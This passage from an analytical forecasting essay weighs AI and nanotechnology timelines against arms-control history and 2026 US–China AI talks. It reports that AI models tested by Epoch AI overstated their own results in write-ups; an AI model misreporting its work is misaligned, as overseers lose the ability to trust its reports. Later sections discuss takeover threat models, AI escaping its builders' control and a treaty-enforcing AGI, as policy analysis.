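|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and the bomb | 6.1% | About 11 years | About 45% |
| Those two, plus autonomous weapons, drones and cyberweapons | 2.2% | About 31 years | About 20% |

Including the three unfinished cases nearly triples the estimated median. This second estimate is still very uncertain because it rests on only two treaties, and a standard 95% range for the median runs from about 9 years to about 260. The estimate also assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of agreement each year until one is reached, which conflicts with the argument about political openings. It also counts the Geneva Protocol as a success even though the protocol had no verification.

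The list excludes treaties that came before the weapon was deployed or used. States banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put them there, and blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war. Including these treaties would raise the hazard rate, but they are poor models for advanced AI because governments gave up things they had little desire to own. The most relevant cases are those in which the leading powers badly wanted the technology. In those cases, treaties came late, required little of those powers, or never came at all.

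### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Hatz finds that researchers mostly use the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, rather than treating nuclear institutions as templates. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. These uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but forecasting AI's control lag from nuclear history requires the two to be similar at least in the respects that make treaties quick or slow.

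Several differences suggest a longer lag for AI. AI is software, which is easier to copy and hide than uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the early bomb programmes. It is also useful for almost everything, so limiting it means giving up far more than limiting a weapon does. According to Hatz, several of the works she reviewed stress that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

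The best reason to expect a shorter lag is that training an advanced AI model takes huge numbers of computer chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that if inspectors concentrated on this hardware, checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that governments prepare the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues favour the same approach but point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controlling chips may not help much once someone has released a trained model.

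Verification may not be the main obstacle. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to the NPT when they saw that restraint served them both, and that a similar AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with past arms control successes on eight dimensions and judges the conditions for cooperation to be worse for AI on most of them. This is one author's qualitative rating, but it agrees with most of the differences above.

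A forecaster might therefore start with an estimate of about 30 years for a general treaty on advanced AI, lengthen it somewhat for these difficulties, and keep a wide range around it. A rule on one use of AI could come much sooner. Chesterman says the idea of keeping AI out of nuclear command appears to be gaining support. Better negotiators might also speed up treaties, although some people expect delays to persist even with superintelligent help.

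### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not signed a treaty on it. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that by late September the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under the current American administration. At the same time, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

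During Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would require using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which was set up 18 years after the first use of the bomb. On this measure, diplomacy on AI has been quick, but a hotline reduces the danger of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build.

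Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nuclear history suggests that this will be hard. Ding, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China and found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

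Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips the same week. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. The understanding is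 a spoken promise that doesn't define "major" or "involved", and it is weaker in form than even the Geneva Protocol.

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One, a scientific panel of 40 independent experts, published a preliminary report in July 2026. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva the same month and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice (quoted in Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Neither body can make rules. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes international commitments on AI as soft law, meaning that they state what governments intend to do but don't legally bind them to do it.

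The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act is binding law in every member state and applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission has these powers because European governments had spent decades transferring authority to common institutions. The Act does not cover military uses, and it cannot limit what the American or Chinese government builds.

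A second binding text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It obliges the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Talks, and a way to send warnings | No |
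| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Human involvement in major military operations | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Evidence and discussion | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties to protect rights when using AI | Yes, for states that ratify it, but not on national defence |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, market restrictions and fines | Yes, within the EU market, but not for military uses |

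For today's AI, the dates of first use and of the first serious proposal are known, but the United States and China still have no binding treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AGI does not exist yet, and a treaty signed before it arrives would have a negative lag, like the gas declaration of 1899.

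## Estimating when the technology will arrive

Forecasting whether a treaty or a world government will come before the technology it is meant to control requires estimating when the technology will arrive. Forecasters do this by asking experts, extending a trend, or working out what still has to be invented. Their estimates have been wrong in both directions. Assemblers did not arrive when their proponents expected, while AI has recently advanced faster than most experts thought it would.

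### Assemblers that did not come

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Each one would build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself, by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions and pressing them together. Copying made the idea powerful and alarming, because one assembler that doubled 30 times would become about a billion. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler expected all this within a few decades. The weekly newspaper Creative Loafing reports that in 1992 he predicted "large-scale" applications by 2007.

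Writers of the 1990s had decent reasons to believe him. Living cells already build proteins molecule by molecule, so physics allows at least one version of the process. *Nanotechnology* (Eisenhart, 1992) presents the argument that technology would keep scaling down until engineers controlled matter as finely as biology does. New probes, which MIT Technology Review described as turning fantasies into scientific reality, could image and move single atoms. A Wired article from about 1993, hosted by EFF, reported that even sceptical chemists conceded that computer-simulated bearings and gears would work if somebody could push the atoms into place.

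That "if" was the main difficulty. The same article asked whether anyone was building such things in a real laboratory, and Pescovitz reported in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* in 1997 that practical applications were still scarce. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, later argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around single atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that enzymes work without fingers. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, links Smalley's opposition to worries about government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that the technology was dangerous. Nobody could settle the technical dispute without building a working device.

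Government spending on nanotechnology would have misled anyone forecasting when assemblers would arrive. President Bush asked for $710 million for the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, but most of the programme's money went to materials, electronics and medicine, which is what "nanotechnology" had come to mean. Funding grew quickly even though hardly anyone worked on assemblers.

As of December 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose, atomically precise factory that copies itself. Researchers can place individual atoms on a surface with a probe, fold DNA into planned shapes, and make molecules that rotate or walk along a track, but these achievements are a long way from such a factory. Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* treats the episode as a warning against the next round of promises from Silicon Valley. Advanced AI might revive the idea, though *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind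 report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cautions that even a superintelligent AI might not be able to reshape matter with nanobots.

A forecast of which comes first can therefore fail even if its political prediction is right. Someone in 1992 who expected assemblers by 2007 and no world state for centuries would have concluded that armed rivals would soon have assemblers. The world did stay divided, but the arms race that Gubrud feared has not started, because no one has built an assembler.

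One way to allow for this is to estimate separately whether the technology will ever arrive and when it will arrive if it does. Suppose a forecaster in 1992 gave assemblers a 60% chance of ever working, and even odds by 2007 if they did:

P(assemblers by 2007) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The overall median would come only when the conditional probability reached 0.5/0.6, or 83%, which might be decades after 2007.

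### What AI experts expected in 2023

In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so the date moved thirteen years closer in one year, during which ChatGPT came out.

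The wording of the question affected the forecast even more than the year of the survey. The 2023 forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for machines that beat people at every task. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Quoting 2047 as "the experts' date for AGI" therefore leaves out a much later answer to a nearly equivalent question.

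The survey is now mostly of historical interest. According to Genewein and colleagues, by 2026 AI had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. None of this is AGI, but a forecaster who still used 2047 would be ignoring three years of unusually fast progress.

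### Extrapolating computing power

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently software uses it. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for better algorithms.

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. Other estimates put the gain from algorithms as high as sixfold a year, which would raise total growth to 22.5-fold.

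This difference in growth rates matters less than one might expect. If AGI needed 10,000 times today's effective compute, it would arrive in about 3.8 years at the lower rate and 3.0 at the higher one. If it needed ten billion times as much, it would arrive in about 9.5 or 7.4 years. Nobody knows which requirement is closer to the truth, or whether more compute would be enough, so we can't estimate when AGI will arrive from compute trends alone.

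Genewein and colleagues think AI could keep improving rapidly, and could speed up further if it automates AI research, but that present methods could also reach their limits by the end of the decade. They warn that with growth this fast, a median arrival date may not be much use for making decisions.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its forecast dates every few months and publishes its reasons. The group's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The group's members considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

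For a while, progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%. Even so, their forecasts moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

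The group originally forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation. They preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes engineers, subtract one to get the gain in speed, and extrapolate how that gain doubles. If engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast, for example, successive doublings of the 0.5 gain would bring them to 2, 3 and 5 times.

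In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, defined as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to AGI, would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

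Their main new evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks on it, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29, or 1.9 times as many, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That gives the speed-up due to AI:

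1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues use 1.7 as the factor by which AI has sped up progress, which is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But this figure depends heavily on its inputs. If AI were responsible for only half of the extra speed, the factor would be 1.45. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 AI would have added only about 8% to the pace. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) notes that METR left the evidence for this out of the public version of its report.

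The AI Futures Project's own model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. A surprise that large might mean that the model was too slow, or that METR's estimate is too high. The group mostly blames its model, and it forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several other ways:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate at which AI's research judgement is improving | July or September 2027 |
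| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research and development AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point gained on a test index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

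The dates are fairly close, but several methods use overlapping evidence. Most draw on METR's study, Anthropic's figures or staff estimates of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too high. An error in Anthropic's data would shift several of the dates at once.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to a slowdown long enough to postpone AGI past 2027 would multiply the 35–65% by 0.8, which gives 28–52%. This technical date therefore already depends on a political assumption, and anyone who compares it with the date of a treaty could count that assumption twice.

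### OpenAI's goal and Epoch AI's test

OpenAI's target date is slightly later. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company has reasons to set an ambitious target, but it has published some evidence of its progress. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

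The agents' odds of success rose from about 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate for the seventeen months from October to March 2028, the agents would complete about 92% of such tasks. Even that success rate would not show that they could do a researcher's job, much of which is choosing which problem to spend the next six months on. Their performance also varied by task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

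*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, tested something closer to invention. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

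This result is hard to reconcile with the February 2027 date in the table. In the typical model run behind that date, AI already matched the median human researcher in September 2026 at judging which experiments are worth doing. Epoch AI tested only one problem, on models that companies have since surpassed, and AI can greatly speed up research without inventing anything. But replacing the best researchers requires invention, and there is much less evidence that AI can invent than that it can write code and run experiments quickly. This is a good reason to put substantial probability on dates after 2030, even if 2027 is a reasonable choice for the most likely year.

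### How earlier technical forecasts turned out

Older long-range forecasts are easier to judge because their dates have passed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy cites an assessment that about 45% of the list came true. The futurist Hines was surprised by the low figure, scored the list himself, and got 49%, with another 25% close. Open Philanthropy warns that many of the items are too vague to score reliably, and that it isn't clear how far Kahn and Wiener meant the list as a forecast.

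Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a follow-up study in which researchers asked contributors to a 1969 forecasting exercise to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Technical and political forecasts in one study

Technical and political forecasts are easiest to compare fairly when the same group made both at the same time. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, comes closest to this. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and some of the reasons for them, and then revise their own. Eighty-two people, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, took part in six panels, on science, population, automation, space,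 war prevention and weapons. Each panel went through four questionnaires.

The table shows scores for eight of the technical forecasts that are clear enough to judge, and for the only clearly political forecast with a date. The dates are medians, and the ranges cover the middle half of the answers.

| Forecast | Median date | Range | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969, one year late |
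| Simple, cheap birth control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | On time |
| Power from nuclear fusion | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station; 40 years late so far |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | About 2025, 35 years late |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved; 36 years late so far |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved; 32 years late so far |
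| Correction of some inherited defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success in 2000 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved; 26 years late so far |
| **Political:** international agreements guaranteeing everyone a minimum living standard | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not achieved; 2 years late so far |

Some of the technical forecasts were almost exactly right, and others were decades too early. Half of the eight missed by 32 years or more. A different selection would give a different result. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), RAND's own review, also counts artificial organs and automatic translation among the successes. The study's experts also underestimated how fast the population would grow. They expected about 8 billion people by 2100, and the world reached that number in 2022.

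The experts were also overconfident. Gordon and Helmer asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% sure each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for even odds. At that ratio, the experts would have been 90% sure of fusion power by about 2004 and of the IQ-test machine by about 2011.

Discussion made one of these forecasts worse. In the third questionnaire, the middle half of the answers for the IQ-test machine ran from 1985 to 2025, which barely included the right date. After the experts had seen each other's answers and a clearer wording, the range shrank to 1984 to 2000, which missed it. When several AI forecasters who read each other's work all predict 2027, their agreement may likewise not mean they are closer to the truth.

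The technical dates have missed by far more than the political one so far, but this comparison rests on a single political forecast, whose date passed only two years ago, compared with forty years ago for fusion power. The political forecast also depended heavily on technology, since the experts expected the agreements to follow from the abundance that automation would create.

The war panel put the chance of another major war at about 10% within ten years and 20% within 25. No such war came, which fits those forecasts but would fit forecasts of 5% or 40% almost as well. The panel also considered 42 measures to prevent war, including a world government, a United Nations police force that no country could veto, and an American–Soviet agreement to stop other countries acquiring nuclear weapons. The experts rated how likely each measure was but gave no dates. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed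 four years later, but the world government and the police force still don't exist.

A political event can come sooner than experts can foresee, as one question in Gordon and Helmer's study shows. They asked the space panel about an international agreement on colonising the planets, but dropped the question because the answers diverged so widely. In 1967, three years after they published the study, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that bars states from claiming the Moon or any planet as territory.

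Gordon and Helmer regretted that they had not set up a panel on international relations. Naroll's forecast of a world state is another political case, but it failed through a wrong assumption when the Soviet Union broke up, and its date of 2200 is still far off. Two or three cases are too few to show whether dates forecast for political events are more or less reliable than those for technical ones. A forecaster comparing the two should give each a wide range of dates and allow some chance that the technology never arrives.

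## Allowing for the effects of technology and integration on each other

A forecaster who has one date for AGI and another for a world state can't simply compare them, because either event could change the date of the other. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and whoever builds it unites the world five years later. Union is then equally likely in 2035, 2045 or 2055. A forecaster who treated these two sets of dates as independent would count nine equally likely pairs. Union comes first in three of them, for example when it arrives in 2035 and AGI in 2040, so the forecaster would give integration-first a one-in-three chance. The real chance is zero, because in this example only AGI can bring about the union.

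The real effects are less certain than this, and some would make political union less likely. Each depends on conditions that a forecaster can at least list.

### A decisive lead

Bostrom thinks a singleton could plausibly form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. The lead would have to be large enough to overcome others' defences and last long enough for the agency to use it, and the agency would have to be willing to do so.

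The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not become a world government. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Americans seriously discussed exploiting the monopoly, such as by building up the arsenal and then threatening to use it. But the United States had few bombs for most of that time, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A four-year nuclear monopoly was not enough to produce a world government, at least for a government that had other reasons to hold back.

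Some writers think a much shorter lead in AI would be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because AI might go from roughly human level to far above it in that time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) replies that a decisive advantage may require a large gap in capability, which would be hard to gain in a few months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent attacker. If Fearon is right, a country far behind in AI could still refuse to be ruled.

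A leader might get around nuclear deterrence by outgrowing its rivals instead of fighting them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AGI lets a country turn its output directly into more labour, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. A simple equation for this is:

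Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. If two trading blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the split is 86 to 14. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it produces 98% of the total. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, the split would still be 60 to 40.

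The leading bloc has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it produces more than half. The bloc also has to accept losing some trade and stop others from copying its technology. Forethought is least sure about this last condition. American companies would have to turn away foreign customers, and Roytburg reported in September 2026 that China was courting other countries with open-source AI. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. But the whole argument assumes that AGI would speed up growth a lot, which most economists don't expect.

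### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world without having set out to. The argument has four steps:

1. The project succeeds in aligning its AGI, which means making it reliably pursue the goals its builders choose. Somebody must then have the final say over those goals, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
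2. The AGI improves AI so fast that superintelligence soon follows. This is an "intelligence explosion".
3. With superintelligence, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. Unless somebody stops it in time, the board decides what happens to the world, including whether to give power back.

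MacAskill and Hadshar present this as one possibility among several. Competitors might instead catch up soon, or AI might escape its builders' control. How likely the scenario is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can manage without outside suppliers. They think nobody yet knows any of these.

Whether an AGI project ends up governing the world also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government-led project answers to no higher authority, so only other countries can restrain it. They could threaten war, or withhold essential components for making chips, until the leading country gave them its model weights, the numbers from which anyone with enough computers can run a copy of the AI. Several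 countries would then have AGI, which would preserve the balance of power.

A multilateral project would be harder to resist. It would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include the whole chip supply chain, leaving outsiders with no components to withhold. So if the American government took over AGI development and brought in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, a forecaster should raise the chance of a de facto world government, even if none of the members wanted one. (Whether it would be a good government is a separate question.)

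Both forms of resistance have weaknesses. Withholding components stops a country from making new chips, but its existing data centres keep running, so an embargo would probably come too late if AGI led to superintelligence within months. A threat of war could work faster if the other side believed it, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. Many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might well risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. By then, though, it might have very little time to act.

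Forethought wants the project to give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests ways for the United States to provide such assurances, including writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI behaves. These assurances would make resistance less likely, but a project that truly could not violate other countries' sovereignty would not be a world government.

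### Cheaper surveillance and enforcement

Technology might also help states to unite by consent. Bostrom expects that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and AI could all make a singleton easier to create. Faster messages once allowed empires to grow, but further gains in speed would add little. Checking whether a rival has kept an agreement is still difficult and expensive. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

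Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes an extreme version. Two countries agree on a treaty and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. They verify that every military and police AI on both sides will obey the treaty, store copies of the enforcing AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still interpret the treaty the same way. A new government in either country could not then break the treaty, because its military and police AIs would not help.

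Such countries would have moved most of the way from a common security regime to a world state, since neither could leave with its weapons, but they need not have founded a government. For this to work, researchers would have to understand an AGI's internal workings well enough to be sure what it would do, which they can't do today. Neither side could have a hidden army, and machines would have to do most of the fighting, since human soldiers could ignore the treaty.

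Easier verification could also make union less necessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers promises that governments might make to each other if AI hardware could back them up. One is that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power between major states. A weaker one is that even if the balance shifts, no state's AI will threaten another's sovereignty, in particular by undermining its nuclear deterrent. A government that believed either promise would have less to fear from staying independent. Progress in verification should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate for narrow agreements more than for a world state.

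### Disasters that create demand for common rules

Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe, such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, could speed up the formation of a singleton by showing people the harm that results from failing to cooperate, as the world wars did before the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded. The victors of the First World War wrote the League's covenant into the peace treaties of 1919. Fifty governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, seven weeks after Germany surrendered and while the war with Japan continued.

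The conference that produced the UN Charter took only two months. But Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, concludes that most of the work happened beforehand and that the United States and Britain did most of it. The war gave governments a motive, but the UN also needed a nearly finished plan and a few victors strong enough to get it accepted. The victors also secured a veto over enforcement, which van der Merwe and Hadshar consider nearly inevitable. After a disaster involving AI or assemblers, there might be no obvious victors and no plan ready.

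A danger that builds up slowly seems much less effective. Chesterman points out that action on climate change remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. Fear of AI has already faded once. After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments on several continents founded safety institutes. Two years later Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the next major summit was about "AI action". Many who attended described it as closer to a trade show. The fear had returned by September 2026, when the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming summit. That summit produced a dialogue and a warning channel, which is still less than a narrow agreement.

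To bring about political integration, a disaster has to be bad enough to change what governments will accept, but leave enough of them functioning to set up new institutions. Even the two world wars, which killed tens of millions of people, led only to organisations whose members kept their own armies. A forecaster might reasonably expect a disaster to greatly raise the chance of a treaty on the technology that caused it, but only slightly raise the chance of a world state.

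A nuclear war, or an accident with an AI well short of AGI, could lead to union before AGI arrives, so the disaster need not come from the technology in the forecast.

### How technology can prevent union

Bostrom's main example of a technology that could work against a singleton is cryptography. A government that relied on strong central control would find it harder to rule people whose messages and payments it could not read. In *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, an online discussion, one participant argues that cryptography will become as important a military technology as nuclear weapons, but is safer when everyone has it. Another replies that a machine intelligence would probably not bother to break the codes, because it could compromise the devices at either end and take the keys. That is a strong objection, since encryption protects a message only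 while it is encrypted. Cryptography is also a much smaller obstacle to union by consent, because a federation doesn't need to read private messages to settle disputes between its members.

Local self-sufficiency would remove some of the economic reasons to cooperate. Treder feared molecular manufacturing would have this effect, and AI might do something similar. Forethought thinks a leading country could reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers gradually enough that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Self-sufficiency would prevent a union only if the union depended on trade, and the evidence for that is weak.

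Self-sufficiency would matter more if states could also defend themselves easily. *Persistent Path-Dependence* raises the possibility that defence will still be much easier than attack once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent. States could then keep whatever territory they held for as long as they liked. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody found a way to overcome them, so defenders would keep their advantage only if technological progress more or less ended while they were ahead.

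Fear is the most immediate obstacle to integration. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom warns that new military technologies could give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and so trigger arms races. No sensible government would then disarm unless it was certain that all the others had. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this fear worse because nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles. Two governments may each believe that they are ahead, or that the other is about to take a clear lead. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would raise the danger of war over Taiwan, whose status is already disputed. Such a war could lead to a new world order, but it could also leave the survivors unwilling to share authority.

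An AI lead that grows fast and in secret makes it easier for one project to take over the world, but it also gives every other government a reason to attack or sabotage that project early. A forecaster who raises the chance of a takeover because AI is moving fast should usually raise the chance of attack or sabotage too, and vice versa.

### How union could change the date of the technology

Rivalry is one of the main reasons governments and companies hurry to develop advanced technology, so a political union that ended it might slow development. Forecasts of very fast progress often assume no such slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if AI keeps growing "without collectively agreeing to slow down".

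Progress could slow even if the union set no limits. Bostrom notes that when one state among many stagnates, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or inspire it to reform, but a bad singleton would have no such neighbours. After the king of Portugal rejected his plan to sail west, Columbus took it to Spain. An inventor whom a world government turned down would have no other government to approach.

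A union could delay AGI by law only if it wanted to and could find secret projects. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced AI chips might delay AGI for just as long as a world state could, and it could come much sooner, so this effect depends mainly on the lowest degree of integration.

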